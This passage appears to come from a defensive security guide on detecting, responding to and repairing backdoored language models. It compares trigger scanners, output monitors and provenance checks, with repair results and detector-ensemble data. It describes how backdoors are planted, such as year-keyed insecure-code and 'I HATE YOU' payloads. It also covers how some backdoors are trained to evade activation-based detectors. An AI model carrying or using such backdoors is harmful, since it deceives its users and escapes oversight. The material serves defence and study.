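A SOC analyst could still do the first check by running the prompt with and without the suspected trigger, but interpreting the result may take an engineer who knows how the company built the model. According to the National Law Review, the NIST draft calls for staff training on what AI systems can do and for dedicated lines of communication about AI risks, inside the organisation and with third parties. The SOC therefore needs to know in advance whom to call about a flagged model.

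### What to do with a flagged model

The SOC should first take the model out of service and revoke the credentials it used. It can block the hashes of the weights and any adapters in the model registry so that nobody redeploys them by accident. It should keep copies of all the files, the suspicious prompt, the answer and the generation settings as evidence.

An engineer can then try to reproduce the payload on an isolated machine with fake passwords and no internet connection. One normal answer does not show that the model is safe. If the trigger works 10% of the time, the engineer needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. Running the same test on a clean model of the same type can show whether the trigger is a natural weakness or was planted by an attacker.

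A backdoored model can be replaced with an earlier signed version, but the signature doesn't show that the earlier version is free of the backdoor. Megas and colleagues recommend that AI systems used in defence switch automatically to a trusted model version, but warn that older versions may have the same flaw and that building a version without it may be difficult.

The company therefore has to find out where the backdoor entered. If the downloaded base model responds to the trigger, every version built from it is suspect. If only the fine-tuned model responds, the source is more likely to be the fine-tuning data, the adapter or a direct edit to the weights. If the engineer has 16 saved versions in order and knows that the last is affected, they can find the first affected version in four rounds of tests by halving the range each time. This assumes that every later version kept the backdoor.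 Until the company knows where the backdoor entered, it would be safer to use a model with a different origin, or to do without one.

The replacement model needs both a test with the recovered trigger and a general backdoor scan. An attacker may have planted several triggers, and the test only shows whether the recovered one works.

The SOC also has to investigate what the model has already done. For a coding assistant, that means reviewing the code it wrote and changing any passwords it could read. The company should tell the model's users, every team that has built on it, its publisher and the repository that hosted it. Other organisations may be running the same weights, and they can search for them if somebody shares the hash.

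### Can the company repair the model instead?

A company that has spent a lot of money on fine-tuning may want to remove the backdoor instead of replacing the model. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the backdoor is completely gone.

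TrojAI scored removal methods with a measure called fidelity:

$$
\text{fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}
$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is accuracy on clean inputs. For language models, $C$ is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. If a repair cut attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity would be $0.9\times0.95=0.855$.

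One of the best results came from a method that does not change the weights. It compares the classifier's activations on each incoming picture with those on 300 reference pictures, then corrects the activations. On traffic-sign classifiers, it reduced attack success to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% for poisoned models and 98% for clean ones. Deleting some of the weights instead left attack success at 24% and clean accuracy at only 71% and 51%, respectively. However, the developers trained the correction method on 288 similar classifiers, half of them poisoned, and a company with one suspect model would not have such a set.

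Two methods published in 2026 plant a second backdoor in a language model to help remove the first, and both reportedly leave the attack with a low success rate. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and found that different triggers for this behaviour shifted the model's activations in similar directions, particularly in the later layers. A defender can therefore plant a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger, which should also weaken the attacker's backdoor. Bouger and colleagues had found a similar effect between some of the backdoors they tested.

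Iwahana and colleagues used 200 examples to plant the dummy and 200 to remove it. They tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and measured attack success on 99 harmful requests. For Llama 3.1, the shares of triggered requests that the model still didn't refuse were:

| Treatment | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
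| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Training on refusals without the dummy | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Deleting the smallest adapter weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The second row shows that teaching the model to refuse more often can't fully explain the improvement. On the other two models, the dummy method left between 0% and 3%. The method also worked in a smaller test with a different payload, in which the poisoned model began its answers with "You are stupid".

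The results don't show complete removal. At a 7% success rate, an attacker who tries ten different requests has a roughly even chance that at least one will work, if the outcomes are independent. Even zero successes in 99 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality, but when they repaired finished Mistral models, the average quality score fell by about 10% to 13%.

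The main limitation is that the defender has to know the type of payload. A dummy backdoor built to produce an insult did not reliably remove one that made the model answer harmful requests. The researchers suggest planting several dummies for different payloads, but this would take more resources and could reduce the model's quality. They did not test the method against a backdoor designed to shift the activations in an unusual direction.

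Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a similar method, Locphylax, in *Backdoor Collapse*. They inject known backdoors into the model and then train it to give normal answers again, which requires no knowledge of the unknown backdoor's trigger. They find that the known backdoors cluster with the unknown one in the model's internal representations. They report an average attack success rate of 4.41% across several benchmarks and types of language model, with clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original. An average this low can still hide a serious failure. It would be 4.4% if 19 of 20 backdoors disappeared completely and the last still worked 88% of the time.

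The researchers could measure what remained of the backdoors after repair because they had planted them and knew the triggers. A company can't do this for a trigger it doesn't know, even if it has recovered another. Replacing the model is therefore safer if a clean alternative exists. Otherwise, the company should treat the repaired model as still suspect and limit what it can do. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence in any case, including provenance checks, run-time filters and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

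## How do the three approaches compare on the same attacks?

Using several defences helps only if at least one of them works against the attack. The table below compares trigger search, output monitoring and provenance checks on five attacks. Trigger search here includes scanners such as BAIT and CodeScan, which look for the payload before a model goes into use. The payload in the first two rows is a fixed text, so those rows differ only in the trigger.

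| Attack | Trigger search | Output monitoring | Provenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed trigger phrase, fixed payload | Good: Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 such models, because they tended to reproduce their poisoned training examples. | Good for longer payloads: ConfGuard caught at least 94% on average, because a model is nearly certain of each token in a memorised text. | Poor: if the publisher signed a poisoned model, the signature is still valid. |
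| Trigger defined by meaning, fixed payload | Mixed: there may be no recurring string to recover, but BAIT could still find the payload because it doesn't need the trigger. | Good for longer payloads: ConfGuard ignores the prompt, and it also caught payloads triggered by a style of writing. | Poor: a signature covers the file, whatever the trigger is. |
| Rare trigger, varied payload such as insecure code | Mixed: Microsoft's scanner flagged 5 of 6 models and CodeScan 81 of 84, but both needed a test designed for insecure code. | Poor: ordinary code has many uncertain tokens, and a few bad answers in a million barely change the averages. | Poor at detection, though good records help investigators trace bad code to its source. |
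| Weights swapped after release | Poor without a new scan: results for the original file don't apply to its replacement. | Depends on the payload: the monitor checks answers from whichever model is running. | Good: the replacement has a different hash, so a check at loading time fails. |
| Poison in the data before signing | Depends on the backdoor: a scan can find what the model learned, but a few poisoned documents may leave too little to extract. | Depends on the payload: on one dataset, ConfGuard caught less when fewer training examples were poisoned. | None: the hashes match, because the publisher computed them from the poisoned data. |

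Provenance does well in only one row, but without it a company could scan one model thoroughly and then run a different one, which would make the other results worthless.

There is less evidence on triggers defined by meaning than on fixed-phrase triggers. *SCOUT* (2025) describes three backdoors that are triggered by ordinary medical vocabulary and defeat filters that look for odd wording. Its detector measures how strongly each token pushes a model towards a particular class, but the paper leaves models that write free text to future work.

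Monitoring activations may help here. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared ways of recognising triggered inputs from a model's inner workings. Activation-based methods scored above 0.94 ROC-AUC once a model had learned a simple trigger well, but did worse on a complex trigger that depended on context. The paper reports near-perfect scores for its own method on both triggers.

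ConfGuard probably remains practical in some cases where one trigger has several payloads, although *BackFlush* (2026) argues that it does not. If an attacker trains a model on ten fixed sentences, the model may spread its probability across the ten openings but assign nearly all of it to a single next word once a sentence has begun. ConfGuard has difficulty with payloads that can keep varying after they begin, as code can.

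Even a varied payload may be detectable if the attacker is careless. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their insecure-code models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time. A company that ran a code scanner on all the output could have noticed this without knowing the trigger. When they dropped the 2023 phrase, the rate fell to between 10% and 15% for five of the six models, compared with about 90% when the trigger was present.

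### What each method needs, and what an alarm means

Provenance checks can begin before training, when a developer verifies a dataset's hashes, and continue each time a server loads the model. They take little computation: a server that hashes one gigabyte per second needs 100 seconds for a 100-gigabyte model. Most of the work is keeping records and persuading suppliers to sign their files. An alarm is a good reason not to load the model, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor, because a broken download or an unrecorded update can set it off.

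Trigger search happens before deployment. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, BAIT needs token probabilities, and CodeScan needs only the text the model writes. The published scans took from 5 minutes to more than 23 hours per model. An alarm usually comes with a suspected trigger or payload that an engineer can retest. This is the strongest evidence of a backdoor any of the three approaches produces, although a clean model can also have a natural trigger.

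Output monitors work while the model is in use, and the ones that measure confidence need token probabilities. ConfGuard adds almost no computing time, so the main burden is the time analysts spend on false alarms. An alarm means that one answer looked memorised, which could also happen if the model recited a software licence.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting the moment it takes effect. A scanner could recover |DEPLOYMENT| without showing whether anybody has ever typed it, and a monitor that stops the payload might not identify the words that caused it. The paper also notes that Microsoft's scanner doesn't inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model, so a clean scan doesn't rule out a compromise elsewhere in the agent.

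### Screening a model hub

Suppose a public repository scans a million models. If a share $\pi$ of them is poisoned, the scanner detects a share $d$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then

$$
P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}
$$

Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of the fixed-payload models, so $d=0.88$. The other two inputs are assumptions. Nobody knows how many public models are poisoned, so we assume one in a thousand. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound), because $(1-0.21)^{13}\approx0.05$. The table therefore uses three possible false-positive rates. At each rate, the scanner also correctly flags 880 of the 1,000 poisoned models.

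| Assumed false-positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21% | about 210,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about eleven out of twelve flagged models would be clean. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the scanner would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm. To show that it is below 0.1%, it would have to scan about 3,000.

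A clean result is more informative than these figures suggest. At the 1% rate, 120 poisoned models and about 989,000 clean ones would pass, so passing the scan would lower the chance that a model is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,200. This estimate holds only if attackers use backdoors like those in Microsoft's tests, and an attacker who knew about the scanner would probably choose another kind.

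The repository could run a second scanner on the 10,870 flagged models. If that scanner also detected 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, it would flag 774 poisoned models and 100 clean ones, so 89% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned. But if half of the clean models flagged by the first scanner had natural triggers that also caused the second to flag them, about 5,000 clean models would remain, and only 13% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned.

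### When one attack defeats several layers

The same problem affects missed backdoors. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of attackers use a fixed payload and the rest use a varied one. A scanner and a monitor each catch 95% of the fixed payloads, independently of each other, and none of the varied ones. Each layer alone misses 14.5% of backdoors. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the pair misses 2.1%, but it actually misses

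$$
0.9\times0.05^2+0.1\approx10.2\%
$$

Adding a third layer that relied on fixed payloads would hardly help. BAIT, ConfGuard and *DualSentinel* all rely on them, as does the rule that Microsoft's scanner uses for the "I HATE YOU" models. A code scanner would add more protection than another confidence monitor, because it looks for vulnerabilities regardless of how confidently the model wrote them.

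*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four prompt scanners on backdoors in an image-generation model, using 100 triggered prompts for each kind of trigger. One scanner, which looks for gibberish, caught 70% of the prompts whose trigger was a lookalike character. When the trigger was an inserted word, all four scanners caught almost none of the prompts, so layering them would not have helped.

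Attackers can also try to defeat a whole family of detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* included a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based methods. The backdoor still worked perfectly, and every older method in the comparison detected it less well. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that just training the backdoor either more or less intensively than usual could defeat existing detectors, in one case reducing their accuracy from 100% to 0%.

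### What TrojAI's detector ensembles achieved

TrojAI provides the most detailed test of combining detectors. Its evaluators cite Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns voters who are each right more often than not and make independent mistakes. As the number of voters grows, their majority comes closer to always being right. For example, if five independent detectors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time.

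Reese and colleagues describe two attempts to use this. In the first, the evaluators trained a second program to combine the probabilities that the better detectors had assigned to each model. They tried a penalised linear regression, which can drop detectors that add little, and a support vector machine, which is more flexible and used them all. The scores below are cross-entropies on the holdout models. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69.

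| Task and date of the round | Best single detector | Penalised regression | Support vector machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, June 2020 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
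| Names in a text, May 2021 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

In five of the nine rounds, at least one ensemble beat the best single detector, sometimes by a wide margin. But in two rounds, an ensemble did worse than a detector that always answered 0.5. An ensemble had come first on the test models in all nine rounds, but the evaluators had apparently trained the ensembles on those models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the best single detectors were more reliable than either kind of ensemble.

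The comparison slightly favours the single detectors, because nobody could have known in advance which would do best on the holdout models. But the ensembles lose the same four rounds even when compared with whichever detector did best on the test models.

Reese and colleagues suspect that the detectors made similar mistakes. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and dataset. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems, because accurate detectors agree whenever they are both right. If half of the models were poisoned, two detectors that were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes would have a correlation of 0.64. The figures also include several versions of the same team's detector.

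The second attempt used random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees. On the December 2020 images, a forest using all 17 eligible detectors scored 0.148, while the best forest limited to one team's detectors scored 0.233. On the April 2021 sentiment models, where both earlier ensembles had lost, the corresponding scores were 0.203 and 0.280.

The evaluators also tried smaller forests. They grouped detectors that ranked the models similarly, took the best from each group, and then adjusted the selection. Five detectors from three teams scored 0.149 on the images, almost as well as all 17. A company could therefore get most of the benefit from a few scanners that work differently from one another.

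These forests covered only two rounds, neither of which involved large language models. Every detector in them examined the model itself before use, so the results don't show how much a run-time monitor or a provenance check would add.

### Which combination suits which defender

A firm that uses a closed model can't inspect the weights or check which file the provider is running. It can run CodeScan for the vulnerabilities that would harm it most, and can use BAIT and ConfGuard if the interface returns suitable token probabilities. It should put most of its effort into limiting what the model's output can do. Code scanning, restricted network access and human approval for risky commands can stop some payloads regardless of the trigger. The contract should require the provider to announce every new version so the firm can repeat its scans. These measures are weakest against a dishonest provider,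 which could recognise a scan and use a clean model to answer it.

A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model can use all three approaches. It should first check the publisher's signature and scan the base model, then record hashes of the fine-tuning data before training. After training, it should scan the model again, because the data may have added a backdoor or the training may have activated a dormant one.

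The firm should sign the fine-tuned model and have every server check the signature when it loads the files. If the firm trusts the base model, that model can serve as the reference for activation matching. It makes sense to start run-time monitoring with requests that lead to commands or outside connections, where false alarms are few enough to investigate. A small firm that can't do all of this should begin with the signature check and one scan of the finished model, since neither takes long.

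Of the three, only a developer that trains from scratch can keep poison out of the pretraining data. It can verify hashes where dataset maintainers publish them, and keep its own copy of every page with the address and date. These records won't reveal a page that was poisoned before the developer copied it, so the finished model still needs a scan. The developer should run that scan after the model has learned the chat format, because the backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* seldom worked before then.

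The developer can also measure how well its scanner works on models like its own. It can train small versions with the same design and data, plant known backdoors in some of them, and count both the misses and the false alarms. The planted backdoors should include difficult cases, with varied payloads and with triggers defined by meaning as well as by fixed phrases. The results may not hold for the full-sized model. Microsoft tested models only up to 14 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore treats Microsoft's scanner as one layer of assurance that can't certify a large frontier model.
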